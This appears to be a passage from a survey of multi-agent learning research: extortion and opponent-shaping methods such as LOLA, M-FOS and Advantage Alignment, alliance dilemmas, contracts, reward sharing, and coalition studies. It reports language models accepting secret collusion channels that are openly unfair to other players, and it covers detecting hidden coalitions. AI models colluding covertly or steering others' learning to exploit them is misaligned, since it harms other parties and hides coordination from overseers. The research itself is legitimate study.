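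Against constant cooperation, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and the opponent averages 21/11, or about 1.91, which is the most an opponent can get against this strategy. An opponent that always defects averages 1. Tit-for-tat also ends up with 1, because it makes the two averages equal, and equal surpluses over 1 can be in a ratio of three to one only if both are zero.

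Against an extortioner, an opponent that climbs its own gradient tends to learn to cooperate. In Press and Dyson's simulations with χ = 5, every such opponent ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 while the extortioner earned 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens. As χ rises further, the extortioner's best possible average approaches 13/3 (about 4.33), but the opponent's falls toward 1, where the opponent no longer has a reason to cooperate.

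A player who understands the situation might refuse to cooperate. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Refusing hurts both players, so it makes sense only if the extortioner might relent. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that, in laboratory games between people and computer players, extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer. This fits the comparison, since there is little point in refusing to cooperate with a program that won't change its strategy.

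### Steering a Q-learner

A shaper that knows how its opponent learns can also adjust its moves as the opponent's estimates change. It can plan these moves using control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. The Q-learner's table of estimated values is the state of the system, the shaper's moves are the controls, and the learning rule determines how the table changes. The shaper then faces a single-agent decision problem, even though its opponent is learning. The estimates can take any value in a range, so a planner would usually round them to a grid and find an approximate solution.

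A simple Q-learner keeps one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. It picks the action with the higher estimate, then moves that estimate a small step toward the payoff it received. A shaper with access to these estimates can predict the learner's next move. If the shaper defects whenever the learner is about to defect, the learner's estimate for defecting settles at 1. The shaper can then keep the estimate for cooperating just above 1 by cooperating in slightly more than a third of the rounds. The learner gets 3 when the shaper cooperates and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of about 1. The shaper averages almost (3 + 5 + 5)/3 = 13/3, the same limit as for extortion.

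Random exploration makes this harder. If the learner happens to defect while the shaper is cooperating, it earns 5, and its estimate for defecting rises. The shaper may then need several rounds of mutual defection to bring the estimate back down.

### LOLA looks one update ahead

A neural network has far too many parameters for this kind of planning. Foerster and colleagues proposed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which requires less computation because it considers only the opponent's next update.

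Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' policy parameters and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction ∇₁V₁, which raises its return fastest if the opponent stays the same. LOLA instead assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive learning step of its own,

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_2 V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

and maximises its return after that step. When the step is small,

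$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^\top \nabla_2 V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

Foerster and colleagues substitute the opponent's step into this expression and differentiate with respect to θ₁, treating the factor ∇₂V₁ as fixed. With δ as the agent's own step size, the update becomes

$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_1 V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_2 V_1)^\top \nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2.$$

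The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures which changes in the opponent's policy would benefit the agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy affects the direction of the opponent's learning. Together they push the agent toward policies that lead the opponent to learn behavior that benefits the agent. Naive learners ignore this effect, which helps explain why they learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

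Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with payoffs of 0 for exploiting, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for being exploited. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and their play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17.

The exact version of LOLA uses the opponent's policy parameters and return function, and assumes a learning rule and step size for the opponent. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the parameters from the opponent's behaviour, in a grid game where a red and a blue agent collect coloured coins. An agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could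 see each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them.

The researchers also checked whether a more sophisticated agent could exploit LOLA. They gave one player a second-order version, which assumes its opponent uses LOLA. It averaged −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA agents earned in the same experiment. But they cautioned that a broader search might find weaknesses that gradient methods had missed.

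### M-FOS plans over many updates

Foerster and other researchers later found such a weakness. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. Each step of this "meta-game" is an episode of the ordinary game. After each episode, the opponent updates its policy by its usual method, and M-FOS chooses a policy for the next one. The reward for a step is M-FOS's return from that episode, and M-FOS learns to maximise the total over 100 steps. It can therefore accept low returns early if this changes the opponent in a way that raises M-FOS's returns later.

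M-FOS doesn't require access to the opponent's learning rule or differentiate through it. In the matrix games it still received the opponent's full current policy, but in the coin game it observed only how the opponent had played. The table gives the average payoff per round in the prisoner's dilemma, using the same payoff matrix as the LOLA experiments.

| First player against second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
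|---|---|---|
| Naive learner against naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA against naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA against LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS against naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS against LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS against M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner becomes cooperative, then alternates between something like extortion and plain defection. The learner always lags because one update isn't enough to find its best response. M-FOS can therefore push the learner's payoff below −2, the amount it could guarantee by always defecting. A fixed extortion strategy can't do that to an opponent that plays its best response.

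To remove this lag, Lu and colleagues gave M-FOS an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and take a thousand gradient steps toward the best response. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using a policy close to zero-determinant extortion. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers were surprised that LOLA found tit-for-tat and that M-FOS found extortion, which theorists had identified only ten years earlier.

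The result against LOLA is less robust. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better result for each opponent. M-FOS exploited LOLA only when trained with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to policies and keeps the best ones. When trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, it earned −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02.

### Advantage Alignment

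LOLA relies on derivatives that are hard to estimate accurately, and M-FOS has to play through many courses of opponent learning. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in an ordinary learning rule. An agent's "advantage" at a step measures how much better the players' actions turned out for it than it expected in that situation. Standard methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage A¹ with

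$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t,$$

where A² is the opponent's advantage and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum records how well the game has gone for the agent so far, with recent steps counting more. The added term has four possible effects on an action.

| | Action turns out well for the opponent | Action turns out badly for the opponent |
|---|---|---|
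| **The game has gone well for the agent** | More likely | Less likely |
| **The game has gone badly for the agent** | Less likely | More likely |

The agent learns to help an opponent after a good history and to hurt it after a bad one. The derivation assumes that opponents maximise their own return and choose an action more often the higher they estimate its value to be. The agent can therefore change what the opponent does by changing what the opponent's actions are worth. Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the policies, LOLA's shaping term also works by multiplying the two players' advantages.

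In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment produced play resembling tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tested it in a negotiation game in which two agents divide items, each worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. Ordinary learners bid high for everything and did poorly against one another. Agents trained to maximise the pair's total reward cooperated with each other but kept cooperating when an ordinary learner exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and resisted exploitation by a player that always bid the maximum.

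The method also worked with more than two agents. In a game where apples stop growing back once a patch has been picked bare, five copies of an Advantage Alignment agent played alongside two exploiters. The copies scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0, and the best competing method scored 0.94. The researchers used the best of 10 training runs for each method, so the scores don't show how reliably each method succeeds.

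Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied opponent shaping to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. The agents accumulated more total wealth than ordinary learners, even when investors among the ordinary learners received extra rewards for backing companies that reduced the risk. But the default simulation barely posed a social dilemma, so the researchers multiplied the effectiveness of spending on climate mitigation by 70 to create one.

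Advantage Alignment still has to estimate the opponent's advantage, so it needs some knowledge of the opponent's rewards. In the negotiation game, Duque and colleagues made both players' values public so that their method would not have an unfair edge.

### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

M-FOS exploits naive learners but cooperates with copies of itself. Two players with fixed extortion strategies would do much worse against each other. If each enforces a surplus three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, so they end up in mutual defection.

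Two extortioners can escape mutual defection by learning. Against a fixed extortioner with χ = 3, a player always gets a quarter of the joint surplus. Mutual defection produces no surplus and every other outcome produces some, so the player gains by cooperating more. If both players are extortioners and both are learning, each has this incentive, so each learns to cooperate while trying to teach the other to do the same.

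Meulemans and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism by which extortion can lead to cooperation. According to the summary in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), an agent that accounts for its opponents' learning first learns that it earns more reward by extorting naive learners. When two such agents meet, their attempts to extort each other make both more cooperative. A mixed population helps because agents learn to extort, rather than simply defect, by playing naive learners, and then learn to cooperate by playing each other. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS on a similar schedule, pairing it only with naive learners at first and then gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents.

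Weis and colleagues asked whether this could happen without dividing agents into naive learners and shapers. Their agents can learn in context, adapting within a game by using its history, without changing any weights. Each agent could then be both a naive learner and a shaper, with in-context learning replacing the naive learner's updates and ordinary training between games teaching it to shape how the other agent adapts.

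The agents played a prisoner's dilemma that paid 2 for exploiting, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Each game lasted 100 rounds. An agent faced another learning agent in half its games and a fixed strategy in the other half. The fixed strategy had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from their opponent's moves which kind they were facing.

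The agents were small recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one round to the next. Weis and colleagues trained some with A2C, a standard method, and the others with a new method called Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI agent learns to predict how games unfold and favours moves that do well in simulated continuations of 15 rounds. Under both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another on average over 10 runs.

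The researchers then tested the mechanism one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and move toward the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by leading it to respond with cooperation on unfair terms. A PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 per round and an A2C extortioner about 1.25, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.
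3. They let two extortioners play each other and keep learning. Each pushed the other toward cooperation during the game, and training between games strengthened the change. The PPI agents became cooperative, but some pairs of A2C agents later fell back into mutual defection.

Two further experiments each removed part of the original set-up, and in both the agents ended up defecting. In one, Weis and colleagues told each agent its fixed opponent's exact probabilities, or that it was facing another learner. The agent no longer had to infer anything from play and could learn to treat other learners separately. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so agents trained only against another learner and had little reason to become adaptable. For PPI, they also pretrained on random moves instead of games between fixed strategies, so the PPI comparison changed two things at once.

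Weis and colleagues argue that labels reduce cooperation because they remove the need for in-context adaptation. Son and colleagues saw a similar effect with identity codes but explained it differently.

Weis and colleagues suggest that this could be a scalable route to cooperation, because large AI models already learn in context and train on varied data. Their experiments are far from showing this. They used one two-player game with two moves, very small networks, and random opponents much simpler than people or companies. The agents also had no names or reputations, whereas deployed systems can often tell whom they are dealing with. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, which the researchers considered long enough for their small networks to treat as endless. A more capable agent might recognise the last round and defect, which could then lead agents to defect in earlier and earlier rounds.

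The mechanism also depends on both agents being open to influence. The frozen agent in the second step was highly adaptable, and its opponent extorted it. The frozen agent could not resist, because its opponent adapted to it only through training and the frozen agent's own weights never changed.

### Shaping a language model

Language models can shape opponents too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to play repeated games. Each model read the rules and the result of the previous round, then answered with a single token such as "C" or "D". In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scored 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

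In the baseline, both models were naive learners that updated after every 20-round episode. The researchers then replaced one with a shaper, which updated only after five episodes, so its opponent updated several times before the shaper changed its own policy. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of each outcome over those episodes. The count gave it indirect evidence of how its opponent was changing, without access to the opponent's weights or learning rule.

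The table shows the average payoff per round after training. Matching pennies is a zero-sum guessing game. In chicken, each player wants to go straight while the other swerves, but both suffer badly if neither swerves.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

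In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned close to the maximum of 4 points a round. With these payoffs, no extortion strategy could average more than about 3.67 against an opponent playing its best response. The naive model kept cooperating and earned 0.10 points a round, when it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply early in training, held it steady for a while to keep the naive model cooperating, and then slowly withdrew most of the rest.

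Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the extra information in the shaper's prompt could explain its success. They gave one naive learner a similar count that covered only the current episode and trained it in the usual way. Both players still ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, though it had to cooperate for longer with those that started out less cooperative.

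These effects are strong, but the setting was very restricted. The models could not negotiate, make promises or reason in writing before they moved. The experiments also used a single small model, and the opponent never tried to shape the other agent's learning in return. It is unclear whether larger models would be harder to steer or better at steering others.

Developers might also use shaping to make models harder to exploit. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Advantage Alignment to train language models to cooperate while resisting exploitation, partly because the method is computationally efficient enough for large networks.

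### When both players shape, and when only one does

Shaping can fail badly if each player assumes that only the other will adapt. Lu and colleagues tested LOLA in a version of chicken where going straight against a swerving opponent earned 1 and a crash gave each player −100. Each LOLA agent treated its opponent as a naive learner that would give way under pressure. LOLA averaged 0.94 against an actual naive learner, but when two LOLA agents played each other, both tended to go straight and they averaged −85.96.

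M-FOS avoids this inconsistency because it can train against other shapers directly, but it was vulnerable to an opponent that committed first. In the same game, M-FOS had to start from a random policy, while LOLA started going straight after a single update. M-FOS lost, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its starting policy as well, it won, scoring 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5.

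The amount of training that shaping requires also limits who can use it. To learn which early moves bring rewards later, an M-FOS agent has to go through its opponent's learning process many times, from new starting points. In the matrix games, Lu and colleagues ran thousands of these processes in parallel, each with 100 updates. A real competitor might learn only once and would be unlikely to restart its learning for the shaper. The shaper would then need a copy or a good simulation to practise on, and its tactics might not work on the real opponent.

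When only one player shapes the other's learning, the player being shaped can end up better or worse off. In Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner earned −1.98 against another naive learner and −1.52 against LOLA, so it gained from being shaped, though LOLA gained more. Against M-FOS, which planned much further ahead, it earned −2.14, less than it did against another naive learner.

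The results depend on the payoffs as well as the method. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested a stag hunt, in which two players earn 4 each by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Naive models usually hunted hares separately and averaged 1.30. When one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. In a prisoner's dilemma where the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, the shaper taught its opponent to cooperate and then cooperated too. The opponent earned 2.86, up from 1.

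Matching pennies allows no such mutual gains, since one player's winnings are the other's losses. A player could have protected itself completely by choosing heads or tails at random every round. The naive model lost almost every round because it kept adjusting to an opponent that had learned to anticipate its adjustments.

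## Alliances in games with three or more players

Two players in a zero-sum game such as matching pennies have nothing to cooperate over, but when there is a third player, two can gain at the third's expense. Each of the two may gain even more by cheating the other. Hughes and colleagues call this situation an alliance dilemma. A zero-sum game with three or more players contains an alliance dilemma if fixing the strategies of all but two players in some way leaves the remaining two facing a social dilemma.

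Alliance dilemmas are common in zero-sum games with more than two players. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 such games at random, and 54% contained one. In 12%, the dilemma also met the stricter condition that steady cooperation beats taking turns.

### Two small games

In Odd One Out, three players each choose heads or tails. A player whose choice differs from both of the others wins 1 point, and if all three choose the same, each gets a third of a point. The table shows the payoffs for two potential allies when the third player always chooses heads, with the row player's payoff first.

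| | Ally plays heads | Ally plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both allies play tails, the player who always chooses heads is the odd one out and takes the point. For the allies, then, playing heads counts as cooperating and playing tails as defecting. Each ally has a reason to defect out of greed, since playing tails when the partner plays heads earns 1 instead of 1/3, but not out of fear, since an ally whose partner plays tails gets nothing either way.

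Now suppose each ally independently plays heads with probability p. Both play heads with probability p², which earns them 2/3 of a point between them. Exactly one plays heads with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the other wins the whole point. Their joint return is

$$J(p) = \tfrac{2}{3}p^2 + 2p(1-p) = 2p - \tfrac{4}{3}p^2.$$

The allies earn the most at p = 3/4, where they get 3/4 between them, or 3/8 each. That is slightly more than the 1/3 they would each get by always playing heads.

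Naive learners won't stay there. If the partner plays heads with probability p, playing heads earns an average of p/3 and playing tails earns p. Tails earns three times as much whenever p is above zero, so each ally learns to play it more often. Once both always play tails, each earns nothing and the third player wins every round without changing its action. Neither ally can do better by changing its action alone, because switching to heads would give the point to its partner.

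The allies could do better still by taking turns to play tails, which would earn them 1/2 each on average. The ally playing heads gets nothing that round, but it can't gain by switching to tails either. So the allies mainly lack a way to agree on whose turn it is.

Hughes and colleagues' other small game, Matching, reverses the rule, so the player whose choice differs from the others gets nothing and the two who match split the point. Against a player who always chooses heads, two allies can earn 1/2 each by both playing tails. But an ally who plays tails alone gets nothing, while heads earns at least 1/3 and is never worse than tails. Fear that the other ally will play heads is enough alone to undermine the alliance, and naive learners tend to drift back to heads and a three-way split.

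### Giving chips away

Hughes and colleagues also designed a longer game, called Gifting, as a toy model of economic competition. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of their own chips to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, nobody has any of their own chips left, and whoever has received the most chips wins 1 point. Players who tie for the most share the point.

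A player who gives away a chip would have lost it anyway, since it would otherwise leave the game, but the gift brings a rival closer to winning. The table shows the payoffs to two players who each follow one plan for the whole game while the third player discards everything.

| | Partner gives | Partner discards |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| **Discard** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Both greed and fear now favour discarding. Taking turns doesn't remove the problem, because everyone can see when the game will end. If two players have swapped four chips each and one gives its last chip, the other wins outright by discarding instead of giving a chip in return. By backward induction, players then have no reason to make the earlier swaps either.

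Independent learners stopped giving chips away and discarded them instead. Early in training, their opponents gave chips away roughly at random, so a gift helped a rival without making a return gift any more likely. Adding a hand-written bot that reciprocated restored exchange, because giving to the bot brought chips in return, much as cooperating with a tit-for-tat player brings cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

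### Contracts that agents propose themselves

Hughes and colleagues' remedy was to let agents make contracts. An agent could propose a partner and an action for each of them, and if the partner made the same proposal, the contract became binding. Agents that could make these contracts learned to exchange chips. An alliance no longer required trust, because neither agent could take a chip and then refuse to return one.

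However, the agents did not learn to use contracts unaided, and the researchers had to encourage them to sign contracts at first. A proposal has no effect unless another agent makes the same one, which is unlikely while both propose more or less at random. Many of the contracts signed by chance are also useless, such as an agreement that both agents should discard. An agent can therefore learn to discard everything long before it has much evidence that a good contract would increase its reward.

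The researchers also tested contracts that agents could break, but with a penalty for doing so. To deter cheating, the penalty has to be larger than the gain from it. In the Gifting table, an agent that discards while its partner gives earns 1 instead of 1/2, so a penalty of more than half a point for the whole game would make keeping the promise the better choice.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) made agreements easier to reach by separating proposals from acceptance. Each agent proposes its next action, and all agents see the proposals before deciding whether to commit. If everyone commits, they must act as proposed. Otherwise, each acts freely. An agent therefore only has to recognise a good plan instead of guessing the same plan as its partner. During learning, agents also account for how their proposals affect the others' willingness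 to commit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, but still defected whenever there was no agreement. Zhu and colleagues also tested a public goods game, in which agents decide whether to pay into a shared fund. Groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents all accepted more than 99% of joint proposals. A training term helped the agents here too, by penalising proposals likely to leave anyone worse off than without a deal.

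This method would not have solved the alliance dilemma, because it requires every player to agree. In a zero-sum game, no plan can make everyone better off, so two players who want to gain at a third's expense need a contract that the third can't veto. Requiring unanimous consent protects outsiders by letting them block such contracts.

Contracts can also be difficult to write. In Gifting, "you give me a chip and I give you one" covers everything that matters, but in a game where helping takes hundreds of small movements, a list of promised actions would be impractical. Language models can write the contract in ordinary words. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models negotiate before a board game in which players hand in coloured chips to cross squares of the same colour. Each player starts with plenty of chips in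 one colour and none in the other player's colour, so they often need each other's chips.

In one version, a separate judge model turned the agreement into code that transferred the promised chips automatically, and a player who had run out of promised chips scored zero. In another, the judge reread the negotiation each time a player tried to move and decided whether the deal covered that square. Agreements in words are more flexible, but the outcome depends on the judge's interpretation. Wyse and colleagues found that negotiated contracts can produce better joint results than ordinary trading. These games had only two players, so they did not test whether the models would use contracts against an outsider.

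### Learning not to know who your friends are

Contracts require someone to enforce them. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) looked for a way to produce cooperation without enforcement. He reasoned that once selfish learners all defect, none of them can learn to reciprocate cooperation because none of them encounters it. His method therefore varies how much each agent's reward depends on the others' rewards from one training episode to the next.

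At the start of an episode, the computer divides the agents into random groups. Within a group, agents receive part of one another's rewards. If r_j is what agent j earns in the game, agent i is trained on

$$\tilde r_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\, r_j,$$

where the weights T_ij are random, add up to 1 for each agent, and are zero for agents outside the group. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, an agent gets 70% of its own reward and 30% of its partner's. The partner might have quite different weights.

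The agents don't see these weights exactly. Each agent k sees a noisy version of every weight,

$$\tilde T^{\,k}_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(T_{ij},\, \Sigma^k_{ij}\big),$$

along with the amount of noise, Σ, which the computer draws separately for each agent and each relationship. One agent may therefore know that its partner benefits from its success while the partner has almost no idea. An agent that can't tell whether it's facing a friend has to judge by how the other behaves. Baker expected this to teach agents to respond to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection.

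After training, Baker tested the agents in the original game, with no shared rewards and no noise. This matters because agents trained only by rewarding them for helping one another would stop cooperating once those rewards were removed.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent scored 4 for exploiting its partner, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −2 for being exploited. During training, each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round. Ordinary selfish learners ended up always defecting. Baker's agents cooperated with copies of themselves, and they defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they had learned to reciprocate at least to some extent. These results are averages over 10 training runs.

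Baker also varied the noise to check whether it mattered that agents knew different things.

| During training | Result in the ordinary game |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own noise and its own level of uncertainty | Agents cooperate and reciprocate |
| Each agent has its own noise, but all have the same level of uncertainty | Agents cooperate, but often even with a partner that always defects |
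| All agents see the same noisy weights | Agents always defect |

Noise alone therefore did not produce reciprocity. Reciprocity also failed to emerge when agents shared rewards almost equally with teammates and knew exactly who those teammates were. Such agents can decide whether to cooperate from what they are told at the start, so they don't need to watch their partners. Weis and colleagues later found similarly that agents defected once they were told whom they were facing. Baker also found that reciprocity was much more stable when agents spent 10% of their time playing as older versions of themselves, which again exposed them to more varied partners.

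With three players, agents could also learn from games they did not play in. Baker had two randomly chosen agents play each round while all three watched. In one test, a trained agent sat out until the last round and then met a player that had either always cooperated or always defected. It defected far more often against the defector. The agents were worse at remembering several reputations at once. After building a good relationship with one agent, they cooperated with it up to 60% more than with a known defector, but only in some training runs.

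### Finding a partner and keeping it

Reciprocity helps an alliance last, but agents in a larger group first have to decide who will ally with whom. Baker's Prisoner's Buddy isolates this problem. In each round, five agents each choose another agent or sit out. Two agents who choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, while the one it chose gains 1. Sitting out earns nothing.

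Suppose Alice and Bob have paired up and Eve offers Alice a new partnership. If Alice accepts while Bob is still choosing her, she gets 2 points from the new pair and 1 from Bob's unreturned choice, for a total of 3 instead of her usual 2. Bob loses 2. He will presumably then stop choosing her, so the extra point is temporary. But an agent that learns only from immediate gains would keep changing partners.

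Selfish learners formed no teams and averaged zero reward. Agents trained with Baker's method split into pairs that often lasted nearly the whole episode. Higher uncertainty during training made the pairs more stable, as did dividing agents into separate groups instead of having everyone share some reward with everyone else. Before each scored round, the agents had four unscored practice steps in which they could settle on partners, an advantage that real allies may lack.

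A more demanding game, Oasis, takes place in a physical simulation. Three agents each lose 1 unit of health per step and regain health by eating from a single source that produces between 2.1 and 2.7 units per step, enough to sustain only two of them. They can also attack each other, and each attack reduces the victim's health by 5 units. An agent earns 1 point for every step it stays alive and loses 100 when it dies. It then waits 100 steps at the edge of the arena and returns. Two agents can do well by keeping the third away from the food, but if one of them gets hurt in the fight, its ally may have an incentive to abandon it and side with the third agent when it returns healthy.

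Among selfish agents, deaths were frequent and fairly evenly spread, so any alliances that formed didn't last. With Baker's method, fewer agents died, and at the highest level of uncertainty a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. This suggests that the other two formed a lasting coalition, but the death counts don't show whether they helped each other or merely left each other alone.

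The method also took a lot of training. In Oasis, 1,000 training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes, and the agents still did worse than agents trained from the start in fixed teams of two against one. Baker calls the Oasis results preliminary. Uncertainty about the reward weights wasn't always necessary. In two grid games about shared resources, randomly shared rewards improved cooperation just as much when the agents knew the weights exactly.

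### What each remedy requires

Contracts work on agents that remain entirely selfish, but somebody has to detect a broken promise and prevent or punish it, and the available promises have to cover the behaviour that matters. Baker's method needs no enforcement after training and no description of what cooperation looks like, so he could use it unchanged in Oasis. But it requires control over every agent's rewards during training. Competing companies that each train their own agent would have little reason to share rewards this way, though they might all agree to use the same contract system.

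A binding contract also gives stronger assurance than learned reciprocity, because it prevents an ally from cheating regardless of what the ally has learned. Reciprocity only makes cheating less rewarding, and an ally may still cheat if it has not learned this or gives too little weight to later rounds.

It's hard to say which method works better because the experiments used different games. Gifting is zero-sum, so an alliance can succeed only by taking from the third player. In Prisoner's Buddy, a new pair creates 4 points and leaves the outsiders no worse off than if everyone had sat out, so Baker's agents may have had an easier problem. His results were weakest in Oasis, which is closer to an alliance dilemma.

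Neither method is much of a remedy for the player left out of the alliance. When two Gifting players learn to swap all their chips, the third player's return falls from 1/3 to zero. In Oasis, one agent suffers a larger share of the deaths when the coalition is more stable. Total reward still rises in Oasis because the agents waste less health on fighting, but it can't change in Gifting.

### More recent work on coalitions

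Some alliances don't depend on a promise that a player could break. *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (2026) analyses two players who each face the same adversary in a separate contest. One player can give part of its budget to the other, and the adversary then divides its own budget optimally between the two contests. For some budgets and prizes, the gift benefits both players. It can help the giver because the adversary may respond by shifting budget toward the recipient's contest. Under the paper's assumptions, any such gift must come from the player with more budget relative to what its contest is worth. Unlike a gift of chips in Gifting, it benefits the giver even if the recipient never returns the favour.

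Other researchers have trained systems to choose the groups. *BRIDGE* (Shi et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning at two levels, one to sort agents into coalitions and one to teach the agents how to act. A coalition's value therefore depends on how its members learn to play. The method came close to the best possible groupings in both matrix games and longer mixed-motive games. However, a grouping that is best overall may still give some member a reason to leave, which is the problem that contracts and reciprocity are meant to solve.

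Language models can form alliances without any training in the game. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) describes an experiment in which four models played Liar's Bar, a card game in which players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and losing a challenge raises a player's risk of elimination. Individual models were offered a secret channel to one other player, or secret strategy hints for the pair, and the offer openly said that this was unfair to the other players. An alliance formed only if the chosen partner also agreed.

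Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of these offers. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints, but only 3% of them led to an alliance, because it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time and Claude always refused. Claude and Qwen2.5-72B, the other model that had refused, often accepted the same tools when Zeng and Rudzicz described them neutrally. So did four newer frontier models that had turned down the explicitly unfair version.

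The researchers then tested the effect on play, using four small open models. Once allies had the secret channel, they challenged claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. They bluffed only slightly more often, so most of the gain seems to have come from their bluffs being challenged less. About 74% of their secret messages included a promise not to challenge each other, and 80% shared information about their cards.

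The allies seem largely to have kept these promises, although nothing enforced them. One reason may be that the models' weights stayed fixed throughout Liar's Bar. In Gifting, by contrast, agents stopped giving because training rewarded those that took chips without returning them. It is still unknown whether the pacts in Liar's Bar would survive training on the game's results.

The other players didn't know about the secret channel, so their only evidence of the alliance was the allies' moves. A developer with access to the agents' networks could also examine their internal activity. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) proposes a method for detecting coalitions from that activity. Its experiments included twelve small agents in three groups of four, with two agents changing groups partway through training. The researchers created these groups by giving members shared rewards, so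 they knew in advance which coalitions the method should find. Coalitions that agents form on their own, and may have a reason to conceal, would be a harder test.

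## Alliance, silence and betrayal in Diplomacy

Alliances are also central to the board game Diplomacy, although only one player can win outright. Seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey in the years before the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centres, which determine how many armies and fleets each player can keep. Before moving, players negotiate privately in pairs. They can promise anything, but the rules make no agreement binding. They then submit their orders simultaneously, so a player can't wait to see whether an ally has kept its word.

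A unit can move, hold its position, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. If two sides have equal support, typically neither advances, so players need allies because a neighbour's help can decide the fight.

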